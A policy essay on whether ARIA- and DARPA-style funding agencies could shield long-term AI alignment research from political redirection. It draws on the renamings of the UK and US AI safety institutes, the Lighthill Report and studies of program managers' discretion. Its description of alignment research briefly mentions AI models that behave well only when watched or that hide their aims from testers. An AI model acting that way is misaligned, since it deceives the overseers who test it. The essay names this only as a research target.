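# ARIA and DARPA as models for protecting long-term alignment research from political change

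## What are ARIA and DARPA, and what would an alignment programme need protection from?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in Britain and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in the United States are government agencies that fund research with a high chance of failure but large benefits if it works. Both give individual research managers unusual freedom to decide what to fund. That freedom makes them an obvious model for anyone who wants a government to fund AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Such research may take longer than any one government lasts. A later government could keep the programme but turn it toward something else, such as more powerful AI, national security or industrial growth. Whether a design like ARIA's or DARPA's would prevent that depends on law, money and staffing. The best evidence is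 how these and similar agencies have fared when governments changed.

### Two agencies and one model

The US Department of Defense created DARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise for national security. It has six technical offices and a budget of $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, and the president has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) reports that DARPA had more than 200 government employees. About 100 of them were program managers, who design programmes, pick the teams and can stop their work. DARPA contracts its research out to companies, universities and outside laboratories, and runs no laboratories itself. Its funding helped produce stealth aircraft, GPS and the internet.

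ARIA is much younger and smaller than DARPA. The British government proposed it in December 2019, Parliament passed the ARIA Act in February 2022, and the agency began work the following year. Ministers promised it £800 million and, according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021), a ten-year grace period before anyone could trigger its dissolution. ARIA's mission, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), is to unlock scientific and technological breakthroughs "that benefit everyone". In March 2026 it had 86 staff and 15 programmes. It spent £152.3 million in the year to that date, up from £30.7 million the year before but still about a twentieth of DARPA's budget. The money came through its sponsoring department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds ARIA and answers for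 it in Parliament. CaSE, a group that campaigns for British science funding, expects ARIA's yearly allocation to reach £400 million by the end of the decade. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, previously ran one of DARPA's technical offices.

Both agencies follow the ARPA model, named after DARPA as it was originally called. The agency hires a scientist or engineer as a programme manager, which ARIA calls a programme director, for a short term, generally three to five years at DARPA, and trusts that person to choose a problem. The manager builds a programme around an ambitious goal, picks outside teams to pursue it, moves money toward the teams that make progress and stops the others. Then the manager leaves. By then some other organisation should be ready to use, buy or develop the result, a handover that DARPA calls transition. Britain copied this model deliberately.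 The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) list long-term programmes, autonomous managers and a tolerance of failure as the features to import.

The freedom in this model is mostly from committees and procurement rules rather than from ministers. The model also involves regular turnover, with about a quarter of DARPA's program managers leaving every year, which the agency regards as a strength. The Congressional Research Service quotes Richard Van Atta, a defence analyst, who praised DARPA before a House committee in 2007 for its ability "to avoid becoming wedded to the last problem it tried to solve". An alignment programme should do nearly the opposite and stick with at least its central problem.

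Four other agencies also provide useful evidence. ARPA-E, in the US Department of Energy, funds risky energy technology and survived President Trump's attempts to abolish it during his first term. HSARPA is the research agency that Congress created for the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. ARPA-H funds health research. Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, modelled the plan for it closely on DARPA's culture, as he explained in The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*. SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, was founded in 2019, and a 2023 law reduced the ministries' control over it.

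### Alignment research and capability research

Alignment research includes work on making AI systems do what people intend and on checking that they do. Some researchers try to work out from a model's internal computations why it gave a particular answer. Others design tests to catch a model that behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched, or look for ways to supervise systems whose work no human can check unaided. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever they are used for, through advances such as better training methods, larger models and cheaper chips.

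Alignment research and capability research overlap. Researchers developed the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers largely to get AI to follow human intentions, but it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. An official could therefore often shift money from alignment to capability without rewriting the grant description.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme looks for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely, while its Scaling Compute programme tries to make the hardware behind large AI systems far cheaper. In the year to March 2026, ARIA changed direction on parts of Safeguarded AI and doubled its investment in Scaling Compute, announcing £50 million for a new testbed for AI hardware. ARIA gives technical reasons for both decisions, and there is no sign that a minister influenced either. But ARIA's legal functions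 cover scientific research of any kind, so a much larger shift from safety research towards hardware would apparently break no rule.

The argument for long, steady funding starts from the length of political terms. A British Parliament lasts at most five years and a US presidential term four, and a research group can spend much of that time recruiting people and learning what does not work. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy argued more generally, in its case for ARIA, that ambitious goals may need programmes of several years, with success uncertain and slow to arrive. Success in alignment is also hard to show to a finance ministry before an election. Researchers want methods that will hold for systems more capable than today's, so they have to retest each method on every new generation of models, and the only visible sign of success may be that an accident did not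 happen.

There is a reasonable case against guaranteeing funding over the long term. AI changes so fast that a ten-year plan may be obsolete in two, and someone who expects dangerous systems soon would rather have a large sum now than a modest one guaranteed into the 2030s. Even on that view, the money has to stay on the problem while the methods change. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, says roughly this about its AI programmes, which have, in his account, undergone bold revisions "while staying true to their original intent". That seems the right standard for an alignment programme too, though an agency that applies it to itself is assessing its own work.

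### Survival, autonomy and purpose

Protecting an agency can mean protecting its survival, its staff's autonomy or its purpose. Discussions often conflate these, but an agency can keep some and lose others. It survives if it still exists and has a budget. Its staff have autonomy if they can choose projects and teams without day-to-day political interference. Its purpose stays fixed if its money and staff keep going to the problem its founders had in mind.

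Suppose a government sets up a unit to find out whether AI systems hide their aims from the people who test them. A new minister then changes the unit's purpose to helping the army buy dependable drones, but keeps its name, budget and staff and doesn't interfere in its grants. The unit survives and its managers are still free to pick the best teams, but nobody there works on hidden aims any more.

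DARPA has been through a milder version of this, in which politicians argued over its purpose but the agency remained intact. According to the Congressional Research Service, from 1993 to 1995 the Clinton administration dropped "Defense" from the agency's name and pushed to broaden its mission to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Congress restored the word by law in 1996.

Insulation here means rules or arrangements that make it harder for politicians to change what an agency works on. Redirection means shifting an agency's money and staff away from its founding purpose, whether or not its name or legislation changes. An agency can have enough insulation to survive and still be easy to redirect.

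### Seven routes of redirection

1. A legislature can change the law that defines an agency's purpose, or repeal it. British ministers can also dissolve ARIA by regulation, with Parliament's approval, once ten years have passed since the Act.
2. Whoever controls the money can starve one line of work and feed another. In 2003 Congress used an appropriation, its legal grant of money for a stated purpose and period, to restrict spending on Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme that aimed to search a huge database for signs of terrorism.
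3. Appointments can change an agency's priorities while its law and budget stay the same. Ministers choose nearly all of ARIA's non-executive board members, and non-executives must form a majority of the board.
4. A minister or president can give a direct order to start or stop something. Section 5 of the ARIA Act lets the minister issue a national-security direction, which ARIA must obey.
5. A government can move the agency to another part of the state, where it answers to people with other concerns. British ministers did this to the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, when they assigned it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).
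6. The users of the results can apply pressure. A manager who needs a transition customer, such as a branch of the armed forces or a company that will take over the result, has a reason to pick problems which that customer wants solved.
7. The researchers' own choices can shift the work with no outside pressure at all. An alignment team may drift toward whatever is easier to publish, measure or turn into a career, and in AI that is often capability research.

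Changing the law requires a bill and a vote, but most of the other routes require neither. Drift among researchers may leave no record an outsider could find.

### The renamings of 2025

In 2025 the British and American governments each renamed an institute that their predecessors had founded in 2023 to study the safety of advanced AI. Neither institute is an ARPA-style agency. Each sat inside a ministry and had no legislation establishing it, so their history is mainly useful as evidence of what can happen to a public AI safety body with almost no insulation from political change. It provides little evidence of how well ARIA's protections work.

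Britain moved first, on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). A government press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave the institute's focus as AI that could help people build chemical and biological weapons, mount cyber-attacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and was to assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it had included social harms such as bias and misinformation in the remit, along with the risk of humans losing control of AI.

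People disagreed about how much this changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, saw the government turning its attention to the use of AI in defence and national security.

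Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models wherever they came from, which is a direct order. But he also wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain could not ignore this. He therefore kept the part of the remit closest to alignment. DSIT also continued to fund the institute, allocating it £66 million for 2025/26. The British renaming is thus weak evidence that a government redirected alignment work, but stronger evidence of how easily a minister can change a remit in a speech.

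The American change went further. Under President Biden, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly, had described its aim as reducing the risks from AI models. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), CAISI would go on testing AI systems, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and take on a new job, representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's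 standards agency, which now described it as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) includes a statement welcoming the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw it as a pivot from reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The testing did continue, which gives the first reading some support. But Carvao seems to be right about the change in priorities, because arguing against foreign rules doesn't show whether an AI system is dangerous, and it gives the centre's staff a reason to prefer reassuring answers.

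The centre has since come to look more exposed. By the autumn of 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The administration had hired and fired a director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited two former officials who said that the White House had brought the centre's officials under an informal reporting arrangement. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics quoted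 in the AP report feared that officials might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop a president from replacing the director or changing whom the staff talk to first.

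## How did Britain withdraw from AI research after the Lighthill Report?

British AI research lost much of its standing and some of its funding after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field in 1972. The Science Research Council (SRC), which commissioned the report, was the main funder of science in British universities and took advice from boards and committees of scientists. Historians of the episode do not report that a minister ordered the withdrawal. The case is therefore a good test of how well distance from politicians protects a line of research.

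### Why the council asked an outsider

Edinburgh was the centre of British AI. Donald Michie started a small group there in 1963, and Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins later joined him from Cambridge. A large SRC grant funded their joint department. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two hoped that computer models would explain the human mind. They quarrelled over this from the start, and Gregory left in 1970. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, writes that the SRC heard about the discord and responded by inviting Lighthill to review the field. Howe took over Gregory's group and later ran the department, so he saw the quarrels first-hand.

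Lighthill's own, more mundane explanation was that applications for AI grants were growing in number and variety, and the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an independent view from someone outside the field. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluids. He spent 39 working days on the review, mostly reading and corresponding with researchers, and called the result a "highly personal view".

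The council also had to decide on an expensive request from Edinburgh, which wanted a DEC System 10, the American computer on which most American AI software ran. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions that the council was apparently worried about the cost, and raises doubts about how independent the report was. Those doubts come from Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), a study based on Lighthill's papers, which concludes that the council gave him a preliminary steer. According to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar's claim is more cautious, and Howe's account is consistent with either.

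### Three categories of work

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, translating or assembling products.
- Category C was the use of computer models to study the nervous system, including the psychology of vision, memory and language.
- Category B was "Building Robots", which he saw as a bridge between the other two. It also took in programs with no robot body, such as ones that played chess or solved puzzles, if they imitated human abilities without doing a useful job.

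Agar points out that Michie had himself drawn a similar picture in an earlier report for the SRC, with two large areas of work joined by a piece marked with a question mark.

Lighthill thought category A had some respectable achievements but had done less than its researchers had promised. Conventional engineering often did better. For example, an automatic landing system built with classical control methods already outperformed human pilots. He judged that the large sums spent on getting machines to recognise ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Category C had mainly helped psychologists, by showing which theories of the mind could not work. He expected substantial progress in both if researchers in category A stayed close to industry and those in category C stayed close to experimental data.

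He was much harder on category B. His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. With ten options at each step, six steps give a million sequences and twelve give a million million, so faster computers soon stop helping. Programs avoided this only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. After some 25 years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player, and Lighthill attributed even that mostly to the human experience programmers had built into them. He admired Terry Winograd's program, which could converse about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but doubted that its methods would work in a larger world.

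In his published report, Lighthill predicted that AI would split up, with category B losing prestige and then money. The report contains no costed recommendations and no call for a virtual halt to British AI research, although some later accounts say he called for one. But the published version also left out all his specific comments on British research, so readers could not see what he had told the council about Edinburgh.

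Some scientists had written to Lighthill that machines might exceed human intelligence by the year 2000. He treated this as another inflated prediction, and he was right about the date. But he also regarded anything beyond 2000 as too uncertain to influence present decisions. A council that applied this rule could not have funded research into controlling such machines on the grounds that they might arrive in fifty years.

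### The replies and the debate

The SRC published the survey early in 1973 with replies from four scientists, and Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973) is still the best source on their disagreements. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that B should stand for basic research, with the aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not a machine was useful or worked like a brain. He wrote that researchers in this area had developed programming languages and concepts that the other two areas relied on, and that without this work those areas would run short of ideas and trained people.

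Sutherland also gave the council reasons to hold back. He thought that much British work on basic AI was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that spending a large sum such as £1 million immediately would not be worthwhile. He recommended an American computer and five to seven years of generous support for anyone capable of a real contribution.

The other replies show how little AI researchers and scientists in related fields agreed. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely accepted Lighthill's conclusions. He thought that AI enthusiasts were claiming credit for programming ideas that had originated elsewhere, and that the label "artificial intelligence" covered activities too varied for anyone to have a policy for or against it. Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, also sided with Lighthill on most points. He thought AI was valuable mainly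 as a source of precise, testable theories of human thought, and he suggested the name "cognitive science" for the disciplines involved. But he sympathised with Sutherland's defence of basic research.

Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' papers without asking for their opinions. He compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics, not for its own sake. He wrote that the choice of problems "should be left to the research workers themselves". He added that a panel of computing professionals had recently advised the SRC to give machine intelligence special encouragement, although Longuet-Higgins thought the panel had argued its case badly.

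In June 1973 the BBC filmed Michie, Gregory and John McCarthy of Stanford debating Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London. The programme was listed as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. In his notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how people or animals realise them. He complained that Lighthill had not recognised this position even as something to refute. McCarthy repeated his objection to Lighthill's three categories in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. In a line that Agar quotes, he wrote that if the categories are taken seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

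Lighthill's criticisms reflected a disagreement about what science is for. Agar traces them to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. That principle made him likely to mark down category B, whatever the quality of the work.

### What Britain cut and what continued

The size of the cuts is hard to establish. Howe describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics, including the funders, that lasted about a decade. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) calls the years after the report a lean time for AI in Britain. Neither history gives a figure for the grants lost at Edinburgh or elsewhere. The clearest number is the size of Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence, which had four academic staff by 1979.

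The count of four probably exaggerates the report's effect, because the university had reorganised the department for its own reasons. In 1974 an internal committee under Norman Feather recommended keeping AI research but changing its structure. The university replaced its quarrelling units with a single department and gave Michie a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. In 1979 two more leading researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to computer science at Edinburgh. The count therefore leaves out several people still working on related problems in Britain.

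Lighthill later took some credit for the reorganisation. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he wrote that the changes following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the letter suggests that the report gave the university a chance to settle an old dispute.

General budget pressure makes the report's effect even harder to isolate. In the mid-1970s, a change in the exchange rate with the Swiss franc meant the SRC had to save £8 million, and it closed its Atlas computing laboratory. This pressure came too late to explain why the council commissioned the report, but it could explain part of the shortage that followed.

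Much research continued. Work on Freddy II, a robot that could assemble toy wooden models from a heap of parts, lasted until 1976, although it was the kind of project Lighthill had criticised. Edinburgh researchers built an efficient version of the programming language Prolog, wrote programs that solved school mechanics problems, and studied how children learn with computers. Geoffrey Hinton, later a pioneer of neural networks, completed his doctorate there in 1977 under Longuet-Higgins. The new department also began teaching undergraduates.

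Britain probably did withdraw support for AI research after the Lighthill Report, with the heaviest loss at Edinburgh and the most harm to open-ended research on general intelligence. Some historians reject the idea of a first "AI winter", the popular name for a collapse in AI funding and confidence in the 1970s. According to Communications of the ACM, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) argues that AI is a bundle of technologies, and that people went on developing them while trust and funding were low. Both are good arguments against a worldwide collapse, but they are weaker evidence about Britain, because membership of an American society is a poor guide to British research grants.

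### The money returns with the Alvey Programme

Official interest revived in the early 1980s. In September 1982 the SRC's successor, the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a more practical-sounding name for part of AI. The council accepted the meeting's findings. The next month Needham, who had supported Lighthill's conclusions ten years earlier, joined Peter Swinnerton-Dyer in recommending a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

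These plans contributed to the Alvey Programme for advanced information technology, which began in 1983. Britain started it in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build a new kind of computer. Howe writes that Edinburgh's Prolog had strongly influenced the Japanese project. If so, research that survived in Edinburgh when funding was scarce helped inspire the project that led Britain to fund AI again.

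The new money had industrial aims. Alvey supported joint projects between British companies and universities, and at Edinburgh these included automated assembly, unmanned vehicles and machine vision. The programme also gave five years of major funding to a project on continuous speech recognition, a goal Lighthill had thought earlier money was wasted on. The department's academic staff rose from four to 15.

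The funding also helped more theoretical work, and Edinburgh's group on mathematical reasoning grew. But the reason for funding AI had changed. Sutherland had asked the council to support AI as a way of understanding intelligence, whereas the funders of 1983 saw it as a key technology for industry. Galanos finds that funders throughout the field's history likewise wanted industrial or military benefits and had little interest in artificial brains.

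### Which routes operated

Of the seven routes of redirection, funding had the most effect in the 1970s. The SRC could stop favouring a kind of research by approving fewer grants, without a new law or ministerial order. The choice of reviewer probably mattered as well. Flowers did not appoint Lighthill to run anything, but choosing someone with strong views about useful research may have largely determined the review's conclusions. Pressure from users came later, when the Alvey programme linked universities with companies.

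Politics may have played a part. Ministers controlled the total budget from which the council made its grants, and Lighthill wrote that the public regarded scientists' ability to decide research policy wisely as "being on trial", so the council had a reason to show that it could be strict. But scientists and university administrators made the direct decisions, and Needham and Longuet-Higgins agreed with much of Lighthill's criticism without any visible political motive, so more distance from ministers would probably not have saved Michie's programme.

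A second source of money might have protected British AI research after the Lighthill Report. An article in Communications of the ACM attributes early AI's vulnerability to its concentration in a few laboratories, its need for expensive computers and its lack of products that could attract other sponsors. Alignment research also needs expensive computers, and much of it has no obvious buyer, so a programme that relied on one public funder could be similarly vulnerable.

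Under the ARPA model, a program manager with a budget could have kept funding Edinburgh's robots even if most professors thought them a waste of money. But the same manager could also have stopped the work without commissioning a survey or publishing any replies. DARPA itself turned away from open-ended AI funding in the 1970s.

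## What freedom do DARPA's program managers have, and who grants it?

A program manager at DARPA can fund research that most experts in a field would reject. The manager needs agreement only from the head of their technical office and the agency's director, according to *Cloning DARPA Successfully* in Issues in Science and Technology. Neither a panel of outside scientists nor the army, navy or air force has to approve the idea. But the defence leadership can dismiss the director, and Congress sets the agency's budget each year.

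### From an idea to an approved programme

DARPA recruits its program managers from companies, universities and the military. In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs studied what these managers do, drawing on about 50 interviews with DARPA officials, academics and companies. A former office director told her a program depends on a manager with a passion for an idea and some vision of where it might lead. Researchers told her the ideas were their own and the managers supplied money and legitimacy.

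One of her examples suggests that both were partly right. In the 1990s a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed a manager a graph with two data points on silicon-germanium, a material that promised faster chips. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third, which arrived by fax the next day. He sent the researcher a small sum, then called a scientist at IBM, learned that the company was studying the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million.

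To start a full programme, a manager has to answer the Heilmeier questions, named after George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. DARPA applies them to every proposed programme, as it explains in *Structured for innovation*. Airman Magazine's *AF Chief Scientist* has the full wording, which comes to this:

1. What is the aim, in plain language?
2. How do people tackle the problem now, and where do they fall short?
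3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what would success change?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which tests, midway and at the end, would show success?

Heilmeier's list of questions has changed over time. Fuchs gives only six for Heilmeier's own period, three of them about measuring progress. ARPA-H (2024), the health agency, uses all eight and has added two, including one about how a programme will ensure equitable access.

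Someone proposing alignment research could probably answer most of these questions well. The last would be hard to answer because alignment researchers have no agreed final test. A manager under pressure to name a test might choose a narrower problem that has one.

### Choosing teams and stopping them

Once the director approves a program, the manager publishes a call for proposals. DARPA's offices also keep general calls open for ideas that fit no current program. The Defense Sciences Office's call excludes research that would mainly produce evolutionary improvements, and the office encourages researchers to contact program managers about their interests.

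Fuchs describes a programme called UNIC, which aimed to use light to move data inside a computer chip. A start-up's founder recalled that program managers got excited about his company's project and built a programme around the subject. The program manager insisted on a manufacturing process that ordinary chip factories could use. Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Sun Microsystems and one group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led teams, and start-ups and other universities joined the companies' teams.

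In the first phase, the teams had nine months to build and demonstrate working devices. In the second, they had two years to design networks connecting the devices, with measurable milestones every six months. The third covered transition. At the end of a phase, DARPA could stop a team that had missed its targets.

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) explains that DARPA's managers can ask outside experts about proposals but do not have to follow their advice. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025) reports that managers face little or no oversight for awards of up to roughly half a million dollars. Larger commitments still involve the director. One manager told Fuchs that he had to convince the director to pay for six competing teams. He argued that if DARPA funded four and all of them failed,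 "maybe you left the wrong two out".

Paying in stages makes it cheaper to try ideas that are unlikely to succeed. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, think it works best when projects can start small, run quick tests and meet clear milestones. They think most natural science does not fit this description because it needs expensive equipment and a lot of effort. Alignment research probably fits only in part. A team can test a monitoring method on an existing model within months, but theoretical work might go for years without a result that reviewers would recognise at a six-monthly check.

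### Powers over hiring, contracts and money

Ordinary civil-service rules make it hard to recruit a leading engineer quickly, pay a competitive salary and end the appointment a few years later. In 1998 Congress allowed DARPA to hire scientists and engineers outside those rules, for terms of up to four years with a possible two-year extension. ARPA-E, the energy agency, has a similar power under its own law. Goldstein and Kearney argue that managers hired for fixed terms have no career reason to build a record of safe choices, since they cannot stay at the agency long term.

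DARPA can also use "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most of the rules on government contracts and grants. Congress first gave it this power in 1989. These agreements let DARPA and a company negotiate terms such as who owns an invention, which helps bring in firms that avoid normal defence contracts. Program managers don't award the money themselves; a separate contracts office negotiates and signs the agreements, according to a job notice for the head of that office on federalgovernmentjobs.us.

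DARPA publishes no current count of staff or programmes. If it still has about 100 program managers, its 2026 budget is about $43 million per manager. The number of programmes depends on the definition. Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only 16 between 2012 and 2019 in DARPA's filings to Congress, each a broad heading covering many separate projects.

Freedom from peer review matters because review panels seem to penalise unusual ideas. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores and budgets. The average success rate was 21.4%, so this gap reduced their chances by 7 to 9%.

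DARPA has been independent of the armed services since its founding. Many people blamed rivalry between the services for America's failure to launch a satellite before the Soviet Union, and the Eisenhower administration created the agency partly to overcome that rivalry. Fuchs writes that this independence also encouraged radical ideas and kept the agency interested in basic research. Senior officers still work in DARPA's building to tell managers what the military needs.

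### The director's hold over the managers

Much of the managers' day-to-day freedom comes from custom, and directors have expanded and restricted it. Jack Ruina, an engineering professor who became director in 1961, began the tradition of leaving research programmes to office directors and program managers. He also used money with no expiry date and funding promised several years ahead. Heilmeier controlled the agency much more tightly, and sent proposals back for what he called a "wire brushing" until they had concrete deliverables.

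The secretary of defense can replace the director at any time. Stephen Winchell, who previously led work on AI and autonomy at the Defense Department's Strategic Capabilities Office, took over in May 2025 as the 24th director since 1958. His predecessors served an average of just under three years, about as long as a program manager. Congress sets DARPA's budget every year through committees that can also question its programs, and DARPA acknowledges it could not do its job without these committees' consistent support.

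Fuchs's study is the best evidence of what a director can change while leaving managers in charge of their programmes. She examined one technical office from 1992 to 2008 and its work on four technologies for making better chips. Managers did much the same things before and after Tony Tether became director in 2001. They brought experts together to find promising directions, paid several groups to work on a common theme, made them present their results to each other, and endorsed new ideas, which attracted other funders.

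DARPA's total funding stayed about the same under Tether, but the share going to university researchers fell by nearly half. Many calls for proposals barred universities and small start-ups from leading a team. Program managers had once connected leading academics, but now they mostly coordinated established companies and their partners. Fuchs thinks this coordination had some value, because the chip industry had split into specialised firms that struggled to plan together.

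Her interviews cannot show whether the new approach produced better technology than the old one would have. She also studied only one office, and two of her four technologies had already reached mainstream production, so the sample leans towards success. But her finding suggests that autonomous managers may not protect an alignment programme's purpose. DARPA's managers kept their methods and considerable discretion, and a new director still changed whom they worked with and what kind of research they funded.

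### Evidence on managers' choices

Goldstein and Kearney provide the most direct test of managers' judgement. They studied ARPA-E because it collects outside reviews of every proposal but lets its own managers, called program directors, decide what to recommend. The agency's head makes the formal decision and nearly always agrees with them. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the projects ARPA-E funded with those it would have funded if it had ranked proposals by review score.

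The data covered 1,216 full proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, each with about three reviews. ARPA-E selected 31% of them. For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals by average score and set a cutoff that would have selected the same number as ARPA-E did. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% had average scores below the cutoff, and managers had chosen them anyway.

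The managers gave some weight to reviewers' scores. Each extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, less than half the increase that strict ranking would have produced. Managers favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if another disliked them. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", though the word appeared in only 2% of reviews. Some managers said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the comments.

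The low-ranked projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. Goldstein and Kearney ran 15 comparisons and found two differences, both for projects that one reviewer had scored especially low. Those projects were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three results, although the second difference was only marginally significant.

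This is decent evidence that discretion let ARPA-E take on more disputed ideas without obviously worse short-term results, but much weaker evidence that managers choose better than reviewers. Nobody could see what the rejected, high-scoring proposals would have achieved. With only 165 projects, the study could also have missed a fairly large effect. Its estimate for commercial interest is compatible with the low-ranked projects doing anywhere from about 14 points worse to about 20 points better. The results came only a few years after the first grants, while ARPA-E's goal of transforming American energy could take decades. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

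ARPA-E's managers can also change projects after choosing them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe managers changing milestones, budgets and timelines, and Physics Today reports that they can quickly end a project that makes no progress. The power to end projects early does not seem to have shortened the average one, which in Goldstein and Kearney's data ran for 2.7 years instead of the planned 2.2 and received $2.4 million instead of $2.1 million.

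Program managers could use this discretion to favour organisations they have ties to. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked whether the managers behind DARPA awards from 2012 to 2019 had worked or studied at the organisations receiving the money. Connected organisations received an average of roughly $16 million to $20 million each, compared with $3 million to $5 million for the rest. They also obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The advantage held after the study accounted for past patents and past DARPA funding, and it appeared only in programmes run by the connected manager.

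Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that managers know things about their former employers that help them choose well. That may be right, but the paper is a preliminary draft, and larger awards could account for some of the extra patents. Patents are also a poor measure of military value. They would be an even worse measure of the value of alignment research, where a useful result might be a published warning that a popular safety method fails.

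Giving officials discretion does not guarantee that they will use it. From 1990 to 2006, staff at the National Science Foundation, a large American funder of basic research, could make small grants for risky work without outside review. Evaluators judged the scheme highly successful. Yet staff could have committed up to 5% of the foundation's funds to these grants and used only about 0.6%, according to the Good Science Project. DARPA's managers probably use their freedom more because the agency hires them for that purpose and then lets them leave.

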